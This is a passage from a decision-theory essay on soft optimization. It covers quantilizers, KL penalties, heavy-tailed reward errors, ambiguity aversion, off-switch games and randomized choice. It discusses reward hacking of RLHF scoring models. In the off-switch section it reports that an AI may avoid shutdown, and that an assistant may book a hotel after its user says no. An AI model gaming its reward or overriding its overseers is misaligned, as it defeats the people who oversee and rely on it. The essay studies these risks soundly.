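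This adversary is much weaker than Taylor's. It can't make the base distribution worse on average, because its costs must average zero or less there. It also can't hide a large cost on a rare action, because no single cost can exceed $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{B(a)}$. On a one-in-a-million action, it can hide a cost of at most 1.4 when $\beta$ is 10, while Taylor's adversary can hide a cost of 100,000 when $k$ is 0.1.

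At this setting, even the vault's hidden cost can exceed what the KL rule protects against. The vault has a base probability of 1 percent, so the rule's guarantee covers a hidden cost of at most 0.46 there, but an owner who finds a vaulted car worthless loses 1. The rule still does reasonably well because it chooses the vault only 2 percent of the time. The owner gets 0.915, slightly less than the 0.930 the rule guarantees when costs are within the limit.

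If the adversary in the 100-action example is Taylor's, the KL rule guarantees at most about 0.43, when $\beta$ is about 1.6. That is only slightly better than imitation and well below the quantilizer's 0.558. The KL rule gives even the worst actions some probability and makes the top one almost twice as likely as before. The quantilizer puts all its probability on good actions and favors none of them over another.

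Ortega and Lee's method works for many other penalties, and each penalty has its own adversary. An agent with no penalty faces an adversary who can change nothing. Designers can use the method to find out what a penalty protects against, but to pass the derivation test they still need a reason to expect costs like the ones the penalty's adversary would choose.

The same mathematics can produce caution as well. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a model that gives a whole distribution of possible rewards $r$ for each answer a language model might write. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training of a model on scores learned from people's judgments.) An adversary who can distort that distribution at a KL price turns it into a single pessimistic reward. In the notation used here, it is

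$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta r}\right]$$

An answer that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 has an average reward of 0, but a pessimistic reward of −0.43 when $\beta$ is 1. The pessimistic reward approaches the average as $\beta$ shrinks and the worst case as $\beta$ grows. An agent that used this reward would avoid answers it was unsure about, whether or not it also randomized.

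### Rare actions and heavy-tailed errors

A limit on KL divergence allows an agent to do a rare thing far more often, as long as it still doesn't do it very often. Suppose it raises the probability of a one-in-a-million action to 1 percent and scales down everything else to make room. The divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

The 0.45-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 0.80 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), ten times the other agent's, but it never makes an action more than 2.2 times as likely. The other agent makes one action 10,000 times as likely, so with $k$ at 0.1, Taylor's adversary can impose a cost of 1,000 on it.

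A family of measures called *Rényi divergences* connects the two kinds of limit. The divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,B) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log\sum_a p(a)^\alpha B(a)^{1-\alpha}$$

The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as $\alpha$ grows without limit. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the actions whose probability has risen the most.

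| Measure | 0.45-quantilizer | Rare action raised to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.80 | 4.6 |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.80 | 9.2 |

A designer who limits the largest ratio also limits the KL divergence, but not the other way around.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, arrive at a penalty between these extremes. They assume that the true reward could be anything whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the base behavior, and have the agent prepare for the worst such reward. With both rewards rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base distribution, the agent maximizes

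$$r\,\mathbb{E}_p[U] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(p\,\|\,B) - \mathbb{E}_p[U]^2}, \qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,B) = \sum_a \frac{p(a)^2}{B(a)} - 1$$

The chi-squared term measures how far the agent has moved from the base distribution and rises with the order-2 divergence. The agent subtracts the part of that movement that the proxy accounts for. The penalty's weight relative to the score increases as the correlation falls, from 0.48 at a correlation of 0.9 to 1.73 at 0.5. Raising the probability of the one-in-a-million action to 1 percent gives a chi-squared value of about 100, compared with 1.2 for the 0.45-quantilizer.

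The weakness of the KL limit matters most when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a strategy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from that distribution is arbitrarily close to zero.

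Suppose the error exceeds any large number $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Errors above one million then occur naturally once in a billion billion times. If an agent makes them occur once in 100,000 times, its average score rises by about 15, and its behavior diverges from normal by 0.0003 nats. If it instead produces errors above one billion once in 100 million times, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only about 0.0000004 nats. The agent behaves normally almost all the time, so its true utility hardly changes as long as true utility has light tails.

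If the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, the same trick does not work. Gaining about 10 points requires nearly 10 nats, however extreme the errors, because the log-probability of an error above $t$ falls in proportion to $t$.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean a very high score with no gain in true utility. The outcome need not be worse than the base distribution, but it could be if the extreme scores also come with hidden costs. A quantilizer can also fail to improve true utility, since Taylor's bound limits the damage but doesn't guarantee a benefit. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that, like a quantilizer, draws from all the actions above a score threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, the agent's expected true utility falls back to the base average as the threshold rises.

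If true utility has no upper bound and the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, loosening the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues show that independence matters with a counterexample in which true utility follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for actions whose true utility lies between −1 and 1, where its errors have variance 4. The errors average zero at every level of true utility, but nearly all the very highest proxy scores come from mediocre actions.

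Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open models that score text (1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters). The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for texts with extreme scores, but an agent that used the best one 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. But other researchers had found that optimizing against small scoring models eventually makes true performance worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those models depend on true utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

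Training itself may also create heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attack exploited the scoring model. With a KL penalty, the score kept rising while a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that measure typically rose and then leveled off. This fits the idea that a penalty should give more weight to the largest ratios.

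*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy. The paper also notes that some large training runs now work well without a KL penalty, including one that scored a model's reasoning by fixed rules. Taylor's theorem suggests one reason, which is that $k$ may be small enough for hard optimization to be safe if rules can check an answer directly.

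### Whether selection is an adversary

An adversary places the costs in response to the agent's strategy, but in ordinary selection the costs are fixed. They can still look as if an adversary had placed them, because an agent that searches for high scores tends to find actions that the proxy overrates.

The difference determines whether caution or softness is called for. Suppose the cost of 10 always falls on one of the ten highest-scoring actions in the example, because those actions score well by cutting corners. The 0.45-quantilizer gets 0.558 in expectation. An agent that understands the pattern takes the eleventh-best action and gets 0.90. If the agent is wrong about the pattern and the cost falls somewhere among the next ten actions, it gets −0.10 in expectation, while the quantilizer still gets 0.558. This is the familiar argument for softness in an agent with a false prior, and as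 before, it gives the agent itself no reason to be soft.

Sometimes, however, the agent does face a real adversary. Traders study the habits of a trading program, and hackers look for inputs that a filter will accept. They learn which actions the agent usually takes and hide the costs there. Demski suspected that adversarial Goodhart effects in particular call for randomization, and the example supports him.

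A Bayesian would reply that the agent should put a prior on the adversary, as it would on anything else. We can do this in the example. Let $s$ be the probability that someone will learn the agent's strategy and place the cost accordingly. Otherwise, the cost is equally likely to fall on any action. The expected true utility of a quantilizer is then

$$1.005 - \frac{q}{2} - (1-s)\,k - \frac{s\,k}{q}$$

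The best $q$ is now near $\sqrt{2ks}$. If $s$ is 10 percent, the agent should draw from the top 14 actions. It then expects 0.77, while a maximizer expects −0.09. Drawing from more than the top action is better than maximizing whenever $s$ is above one in 1,000.

Worked out in full, the Bayesian reply leads to softness here. This is consistent with the proof that a Bayesian should simply maximize, because that proof assumes that the value of an outcome depends on the action and not on how the agent chose it. An adversary who responds to the agent's strategy breaks that assumption. The agent still maximizes expected true utility, but it does so over strategies, and the best strategy is a soft one. Softness therefore passes the derivation test. It can also pass the growth test, because as long as the agent can't find out where the cost is before it acts, it still needs to be unpredictable even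 if it learns more about the adversary's aims and methods.

A real adversary may also change the base distribution. Suppose a school hires at random from the teachers whose students' test scores are in the top tenth. Among past teachers, only a few reached the top tenth by drilling students for the test, so the average hidden cost was small. Once applicants learn the rule, many more of them will drill their students. The old figure for $k$ is then wrong, and the quantilizer's guarantee no longer holds.

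When nobody is responding to the strategy, designers who can put probabilities on where the costs lie should use them, and doing so will make them cautious. Designers who know $k$ but can't put any probabilities on the location of the costs could still choose the strategy with the best worst case. They would then be responding to their own ignorance as if an adversary had hidden the costs, and whether that is rational is a separate question.

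## Whether aversion to ambiguity is rational

Choosing the strategy with the best worst case is one response to what economists call *ambiguity*, or uncertainty without known probabilities. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this response is rational or whether an agent should instead settle on some probabilities and maximize expected utility.

### Ellsberg's urn

The dispute goes back to a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose one of four bets, each paying $10 if you win, and then draw a ball.

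| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $3.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $6.67 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Both times they pick the bet with known odds, a preference called *ambiguity aversion*. No single prior fits both choices. The first makes sense only if they think red is more likely than black, and the second only if they think black is more likely than red, since yellow wins either way.

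These choices violate the *sure-thing principle*, an axiom that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. The principle is that if two options have the same result whenever some event occurs, the preference between them should not depend on what that result is. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If they both paid $10 on yellow instead, they would become the other two bets, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Savage proved that an agent who obeys this principle and a few other axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility under a single prior.

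### Quantilizing as a worst-case rule

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does fit the usual choices. Under *maxmin expected utility*, an agent has a set $\mathcal{C}$ of priors and ranks each option $f$ by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

For the urn, let $\mathcal{C}$ contain every prior that gives red a probability of one third, and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. The last column of the table then lists the values.

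A quantilizer that sets $q$ to get the best guarantee follows the same rule. Let $K$ be the set of cost functions that Taylor's adversary may choose, given the limit $k$ on their average. Let $\mathcal{C}$ contain every probability distribution over $K$. For any strategy $p$,

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}\Big[\sum_a p(a)\big(U(a) - c(a)\big)\Big] = \min_{c \in K} \sum_a p(a)\big(U(a) - c(a)\big)$$

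The two sides are equal because a prior affects the left side only through the average cost it gives each action, and an average of cost functions in $K$ is also in $K$.

In the earlier example with 100 actions and $k = 0.1$, taking a single action is like betting on black, because its hidden cost could be anything from 0 to 10. Imitating the base distribution is like betting on black or yellow, because the expected cost is at most 0.1 whichever actions carry the costs. The quantilizer randomizes over actions for the same reason that a maxmin agent would rather toss a coin to choose between black and yellow than bet on either one outright.

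Under the derivation test, an agent's attitude to risk can count as one of the things it cares about. If its attitude to ambiguity can count too, softness passes the test for an agent with this set of priors. But this justifies softness only to the extent that the attitude to ambiguity is justified, and that attitude may be a mistake.

### Less extreme attitudes

Maxmin considers only the worst prior. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a *smooth* model in 2005 that gives each candidate prior a weight $\mu(P)$ and ranks options by

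$$\sum_P \mu(P)\,\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a curve that flattens as it rises, so unfavorable priors count for more. If $\phi$ were a straight line, the agent would be an ordinary Bayesian. Suppose every split of the 60 balls is equally likely and $\phi$ is the square root. The bet on black is then worth a sure $2.93, compared with $3.33 for red. The bet on "red or yellow" is worth $6.52, compared with $6.67 for "black or yellow".

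A smooth agent can be soft purely because of its attitude to ambiguity, even if it has a probability for everything. A Bayesian who thinks a single hidden cost of 10 is equally likely to fall on any of the 100 actions takes the top action, as before. If a smooth agent with the same belief treats each possible location of the cost as a separate prior and has $\phi(x) = -e^{-x}$, the best quantilizer by its standards draws from the top 12 actions.

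The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed *multiplier preferences*, which start from one reference prior $P_0$ and let an adversary distort it at a price $\theta$:

$$\min_P \Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\Big\} = -\theta \log \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-u(f)/\theta}\big]$$

With $\theta$ written as $1/\beta$, the right-hand side is the pessimistic reward that Hahami and colleagues derived for language models. It ranks options exactly as an ordinary Bayesian would with prior $P_0$ and the more risk-averse utility function $-e^{-u/\theta}$. An agent with these preferences can't make both of Ellsberg's choices. For instance, if $P_0$ gives red and black a third each, the agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black.

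Multiplier preferences look very similar to KL-regularized choice, but they penalize the adversary for distorting the agent's beliefs, while KL-regularized choice penalizes the agent for departing from the base distribution over actions. In the pink-car example, suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that a vaulted car would be worthless to its owner. The vault is then worth 0.995 on average, so a Bayesian prefers it to the respray, which is worth 0.99. With $\theta$ at 0.5, an agent with multiplier preferences acts as if the chance were 3.6 percent, values the vault at 0.984 with the penalty included, and always chooses the respray. The KL rule with $\beta$ at 100 randomizes, and still chooses the vault 22 percent of the time.

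### The case against ambiguity aversion

In 2009, *Economics and Philosophy* published an exchange about whether any of these attitudes is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behavior that most economists would call absurd. They had worked through the cases in a 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, by turning Ellsberg's urn into a two-step problem.

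In the first case, an agent can pay a nonrefundable fee to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if not, it bets on red or black. If the fee is $3, the best plan under maxmin is to pay it and bet on black, which guarantees an expected $3.67 after the fee. If the fee is above $3.33, the best plan is not to pay and to bet on red. When the agent places its bet, it knows the ball isn't yellow and any fee it paid is a sunk cost, so the remaining choice is the same in both cases. Yet an agent that keeps to its plan bets on black if it paid and on red if it didn't.

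An agent could avoid this by reconsidering after the news, using Bayes' rule to update every prior in its set, but it may then refuse free information. Suppose it will receive $10 if the ball is yellow and must otherwise bet on red or black. In advance it prefers black, since "black or yellow" guarantees an expected $6.67 and "red or yellow" only $3.33. But once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, while the probability of red is at least one third, so it switches to red. An agent that foresees this switch would pay up to $3.33 not to hear the news. One that doesn't foresee it might pay a small fee for the chance to bet on black later, then bet on red, which it could have done for free.

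Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that the agent should prevent the switch by discarding any priors that would make it abandon its plan. In the sunk-cost case, an agent that paid $3 has to discard every prior under which fewer than 15 of the 90 balls are black. After the news, it puts the probability of black between one third and two thirds. If it hadn't paid, it would have learned the same fact about the ball but kept all its priors, and put the probability between zero and two thirds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that these sets of priors are not beliefs in the usual sense, because beliefs should change only in response to facts.

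People who make Ellsberg's choices may be misapplying a good rule of thumb. Someone who offers you a bet in ordinary life often knows more than you do or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown odds. Nobody can manipulate Ellsberg's urn, so on this view, avoiding that bet is a mistake. A 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy offers some support: 96 percent of the subjects who could correctly combine known probabilities were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 percent of those who couldn't were averse to it.

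This diagnosis would also limit the case for soft optimization. It supports softness against real adversaries, but not against hidden costs that nobody placed.

### Trade-offs or errors

In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) replied that the supposed absurdities are trade-offs. An agent might want to decide only on the basis of what can still happen (*consequentialism*), to carry out the plan it made at the start (*dynamic consistency*), and to be free to take any attitude to ambiguity. It can't have all three, because an agent that always satisfies the first two obeys the sure-thing principle, which limits its attitudes to ambiguity. The agent that responds to sunk costs has given up consequentialism, and the one that refuses information has given up dynamic consistency.

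In Siniscalchi's view, an agent that refuses information gives it up in order to commit itself to a plan. If the agent could bind itself to a plan, free information could never hurt, because it could bind itself to ignore the information. He modifies the example to make the information useful. Without it, the agent must choose between "red or yellow" and "black", so the best it can guarantee is $3.33. If it will learn whether the ball is yellow before it bets, it can plan to bet on yellow if it is and on black if it isn't, which guarantees $6.67. But it knows that it would switch from black to red after learning that the ball isn't yellow, which brings the guarantee back to $3.33. The information therefore adds $3.33 to the guarantee only if the agent can bind itself.

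Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They wrote that a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes can't reason away the craving, but an agent that dislikes the consequences of its model of the urn can change the model. Siniscalchi answers that an agent whose preferences survive reflection has no reason to be embarrassed by them, and that the critics are expressing their own taste for dynamic consistency. This is a good defense of people, whose preferences a theorist has to take as given. It is weaker for an artificial agent, because the designers choose its preferences and can decide whether to accept these drawbacks.

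Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' doubts about giving up consequentialism. He constructs a case in which an agent discards priors so that it can keep to its plan. Whether the agent perceives ambiguity after the same news then depends on a payoff it can no longer receive. He is less persuaded that ambiguity aversion comes from misapplied rules of thumb, since Ellsberg's pattern appears across many countries and age groups and some experiments have tried to control for such mistakes.

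Mukerji's *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling* (2009) objected that many of the arguments don't apply to newer models, and that Ellsberg's examples are not the best illustration of why a reasonable person might be sensitive to ambiguity. The newer models may manage the trade-off better, but Siniscalchi's result means they can't avoid it if they allow Ellsberg's choices. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credited the pioneers of the field with exposing a real weakness in Bayesian methods, which don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

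### Precision without evidence

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's contribution to the exchange, *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), is mainly about that weakness. They imagine that you see a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and don't know what either word means. A Bayesian must assign a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. Any number is consistent with Savage's axioms, but Gilboa and his coauthors think it would be irrational to pick one and insist on it.

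A health official may have to decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others, with unknown probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues don't think the official should invent a prior and act on it. They describe two common alternatives, which are to follow a default, such as standard medical practice, unless there is good reason to depart from it, or to plan for the worst case. They consider neither perfectly rational, but they don't think obeying Savage's axioms with an arbitrary prior is perfectly rational either. *Rationality of belief* (2012) concludes that the Bayesian approach is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational belief.

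A quantilizer combines both approaches, since it uses the base distribution as a default and guards against the worst costs. It still needs a value for $k$, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that replacing one subjective prior with a subjective set of priors gives the modeler even more freedom. But $k$ is a single average, and a record of ordinary actions may be enough to estimate it.

Gilboa and colleagues also find the sure-thing principle less compelling when the possible states of the world are artificial. To apply Savage's theory to the 100 actions, we have to imagine states that each specify the hidden cost of every action. The agent will see only the cost of the action it takes, so it will never learn which state was real.

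This is the best argument that softness can pass the derivation test without a real adversary. It applies only while the agent has too little evidence to justify a prior, so this kind of softness would fail the growth test if the agent could eventually learn which actions are harmful.

### Which charges apply to a soft optimizer

In the setting of Taylor's theorem, a quantilizer has no reason to refuse information about costs. Its set of priors contains every distribution over the cost functions in $K$, so information can only rule out some of those functions, which can't make the worst case worse. In the urn example, however, the agent starts out knowing that the probability of red is exactly one third, and learning that the ball isn't yellow makes that probability unknown.

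All three charges apply again if $k$ is an average over different circumstances. Suppose two kinds of day are equally common, with the same 100 actions and scores on each. The hidden cost of ordinary actions averages at most 0.1 over both kinds, so it could average 0.2 on one kind and zero on the other. An agent that doesn't know which kind of day it is does best to draw from the top 45 actions, which guarantees 0.558. Once it knows, it must allow for an average cost of 0.2 on either kind, and does best to draw from the top 63. But judged in advance, drawing from the top 63 on both kinds of day guarantees only 0.531, so the agent prefers not to learn which kind of day it is.

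The agent could keep to its original plan, but then its choice today depends on its schedule for other days. If the designers switched it off on one kind of day, the adversary could put the whole cost on the other kind, and the best plan in advance would be to draw from the top 63. Two agents with the same information and options today would then choose differently because only one of them is scheduled to run on the other kind of day. To justify both choices by beliefs about today, one agent would have to put the average cost at no more than 0.1 and the other would have to allow for 0.2. Designers can hold the agent to its original plan by fixing $q$ in advance, which gives it the commitment that Siniscalchi's agent lacks.

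Soft rules with a fixed strength don't need a set of priors at all. They limit the agent's strategy and let it maximize the expected score within that limit. The most it can achieve is

$$W(U) = \max_p \Big[\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - R(p)\Big]$$

For the KL rule, $R(p)$ is the KL penalty. For a quantilizer, $R(p)$ is zero if no action is more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, and infinite otherwise. Free information that improves the estimates in $U$ can't lower the expected value of $W$, because the agent could ignore it and keep its old strategy. Penalizing departures from the base distribution therefore doesn't make an agent averse to information about its score.

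With the KL rule, however, free information can lower the average score itself. Suppose two plans are equally common in the base distribution, $\beta$ is 10, and one plan scores 0.5 more than the other on average. The agent chooses the better plan 99.3 percent of the time and gains an average of 0.497 over always taking the worse one. Now suppose a free test would reveal whether the difference is 0.2 or 0.8, which are equally likely. If it is 0.2, the agent chooses the better plan only 88 percent of the time, and this lowers its average gain across both results to 0.488. Designers who care only about the score would skip the test. A quantilizer doesn't have this problem, because its rule applies no penalty within its limit.

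### Asking before acting

Aversion to information matters for safety because people may rely on an AI system to ask before it acts. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that is unsure what a human wants can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60 percent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

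The case for asking resembles a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. If an agent will learn which event $E$ has occurred, then

$$\sum_E P(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[u(f) \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[u(f)]$$

Free information therefore never makes a decision worse on average if the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that an ambiguity-averse agent doesn't meet these conditions, so it may have no incentive to learn what Alice wants. The theorem also doesn't hold for an agent that isn't certain it will maximize expected utility, as the KL example shows.

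But ordinary maximizers may not ask either. Suppose Rob thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. Asking Alice and doing what she says is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable, but less than 40 if more than about 1.2 percent of them are misleading. Rob would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then decide for itself, but at an error rate of 2 percent it would book even if she said no. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an AI system with private information sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even when it is helping a perfectly rational human.

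A worst-case rule would make Rob more restrained here. If Rob guards against every value from −10 to 90, the worst expected result is −10 for booking outright and, if 2 percent of answers are misleading, −0.2 for asking. Doing nothing is worth zero, so Rob does nothing, which is safe but not much use to Alice.

A quantilizer may fail to ask permission because asking is rare in its base distribution, which has nothing to do with ambiguity. If people ask permission once in 1,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer that imitates them asks at most once in 100, however valuable the answer would be. To make it ask more often, designers have to make asking more common in the base distribution.

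## Whether choosing at random can be rational

Quantilizers and KL-regularized agents both use what game theorists call a *mixed strategy*, meaning that they assign a probability to each action and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Even people who accept the case for restraint may object to the randomness, since an agent could also restrain itself by choosing one modest action without randomizing.

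### Why a mixture never beats its best part

*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) starts with a driver who approaches a stop sign at an empty intersection and wonders whether a police officer is watching. Suppose the chance of an officer is 10 percent, a ticket is a loss of 20 units, and stopping is a loss of 1.1. The expected loss is then 2 for driving through, 1.1 for stopping, and 1.55 for flipping a fair coin to decide. Flipping the coin is worse than stopping because half the time it leads the driver to drive through.

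The general proof works the same way. Let $P(s)$ be the agent's probability for each state of the world $s$, and let $V(a,s)$ be the true utility of action $a$ in that state. A mixed strategy $p$ is then worth

$$\sum_s P(s) \sum_a p(a)\,V(a,s) \;=\; \sum_a p(a) \sum_s P(s)\,V(a,s) \;=\; \sum_a p(a)\,\mathbb{E}[V(a)] \;\le\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

The expected utility of a mixture of actions is the average of their expected utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed that of the best action. It equals that maximum only if every action the mixture might select is tied for best. In a tie, the agent may choose at random but never has to. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, adds that allowing random choice doesn't simplify a tie between two actions, because the agent can then choose among infinitely many equally good mixtures as well as the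 two actions themselves.

Icard sets out what the proof assumes. The agent needs a prior, since without $P(s)$ there is nothing to average over. The state must also not react to the choice. We can swap the two sums only because $P(s)$ stays the same whatever $p$ is. (The proof also ignores limits on memory, which randomizing can partly make up for.)

An agent may lack a prior because it has run out of time. A soccer player taking a penalty kick has a fraction of a second to choose a side. If he picks left or right with equal probability, he has an even chance of sending the ball away from the goalkeeper's dive, however good the goalkeeper is at predicting kicks. Icard thinks it is rational to take whatever option looks best when thinking has to stop, even if that option involves randomizing and more thought would have led to a definite choice. This is a sound reason to randomize, but it fails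 the growth test, because the agent would stop randomizing if it had time to work out a good prior.

### Opponents who watch or predict

The proof's other assumption fails when an opponent responds to the agent's strategy. Suppose your opponent at rock-paper-scissors learns your probabilities before moving. If you play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent will always play paper, and you will lose a quarter of a point per round on average. Playing each a third of the time raises your average to zero, which is the best you can do. But if your opponent doesn't respond to you, and you think they are even slightly more likely to play rock than the other two, which you consider equally likely, you should play paper every time.

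Some opponents only predict, as in a philosophers' puzzle called Death in Damascus. A woman must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is already waiting in the city where an oracle predicted she would go. Her choice can't move Death, but as Icard notes of such cases, even leaning toward one option is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, so her beliefs about where Death is shift as she decides. Flipping a coin raises her chance of survival from zero to one half if the oracle can foresee that she will flip it but not how it will land. If the oracle can also foresee what she does after the coin lands, flipping doesn't help.

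Zollman argues that the benefit in these cases comes from other people's uncertainty, and that the agent's own uncertainty is a side effect. The woman would do just as well if she could decide on Aleppo without the oracle being able to tell. He illustrates this with a simplified version of a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analyzed in 1949. Each player puts in \$1. The bettor has a hidden card numbered between 0 and 1, and the responder's card, say 0.5, is face up. The bettor can bet \$2 or not, the responder can call or fold, and the higher card wins. The bettor should bet with every winning card and bluff with half the losing ones. A third of the bets are then bluffs, so the responder, who pays \$2 for a chance at \$4, does no better by calling than by folding.

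The bettor could toss a coin to decide when to bluff, but bluffing with every card below 0.25 and never with a card between 0.25 and 0.5 works just as well, because the responder can't see the card. A trading program could likewise hide its habits from rivals by following a fixed rule that depends on a secret number. The case for softness against real adversaries is therefore a case for being unpredictable to them, and a random draw is one convenient way to do that.

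Distrust can also be a reason to randomize. Zollman describes a scientist, Ann, whose colleague Bob suspects that she would assign patients to treatments in whatever way favors her preferred drug. She assigns patients at random so that Bob will believe her results, but she would rather choose the assignment herself if she could convince him that it was random. Designers who don't trust an agent's judgment are in Bob's position. They have a reason to leave the agent's choice partly to chance, but their distrust doesn't give the agent a reason to want that.

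### The traveler's coin

An agent with a set of priors instead of just one can strictly prefer to decide by coin flip, even if nobody is trying to outwit it. Zollman's example is a traveler choosing between a short trip with a tight connection and a longer, safer one. The first leg of the short trip is late 20 percent of the time on average and up to 70 percent of the time in bad weather, and forecasters expect bad weather. Her airline is more reliable than most, but she doesn't know by how much, so she allows for any probability of delay between 0.2 and 0.7.

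Suppose the short trip is worth 1 if its first leg is on time and 0 if that leg is late. The long trip is worth 0.6 if the short trip's first leg is late, but only 0.2 if it is on time, because the traveler will then spend the extra hours regretting her choice.

| Booking | Expected value if delay has probability 0.2 | Expected value if delay has probability 0.7 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
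| Short trip | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long trip | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Fair coin | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Under maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their worst case, she should flip the coin. This is consistent with the linearity proof, because for each probability of delay the coin is worth the average of the two trips and never beats the better one. The coin has a better worst case than either trip because the trips do badly at opposite ends of the range of probabilities. A biased coin that picks the short trip two times in seven has an even better worst case, since it is worth 0.43 whatever the probability of delay.

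Once the coin lands, her worst case drops from 0.39 to 0.30 if it picked the short trip, or to 0.28 if it picked the long one. If it picked the long trip, she also wishes she had booked the short one without flipping. Either way she would rather flip again, and the next result will disappoint her for the same reason. Zollman points out that she would prefer a friend to flip the coin, book the trip and not tell her the result. A Bayesian never has this problem, because she flips a coin only between options that she values equally.

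Zollman thinks any theory on which an agent strictly prefers a mixture faces some version of this difficulty. If the agent prefers the mixture to one of its parts, learning that the coin has picked that part is bad news for the agent.

### A quantilizer after its draw

A quantilizer that reconsidered its draw would have a similar problem. In the earlier example with 100 actions, the adversary could hide a loss of 10 on any single action, and the 0.45-quantilizer guaranteed 0.558. If the agent draws an action that scores 0.78 and then applies the same worst-case reasoning to that action alone, its guarantee falls to −9.22. A new draw still has a guarantee of 0.558, so the agent draws again, and it may never act.

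Allowing only one draw could make things worse. If the agent can still switch to another action, it will compare the actions' worst cases, and every action could lead to the same loss of 10. The top-scoring action then has the best worst case, at −9, so the agent becomes the proxy maximizer that its designers wanted to avoid. If doing nothing is an option, the agent will choose that instead.

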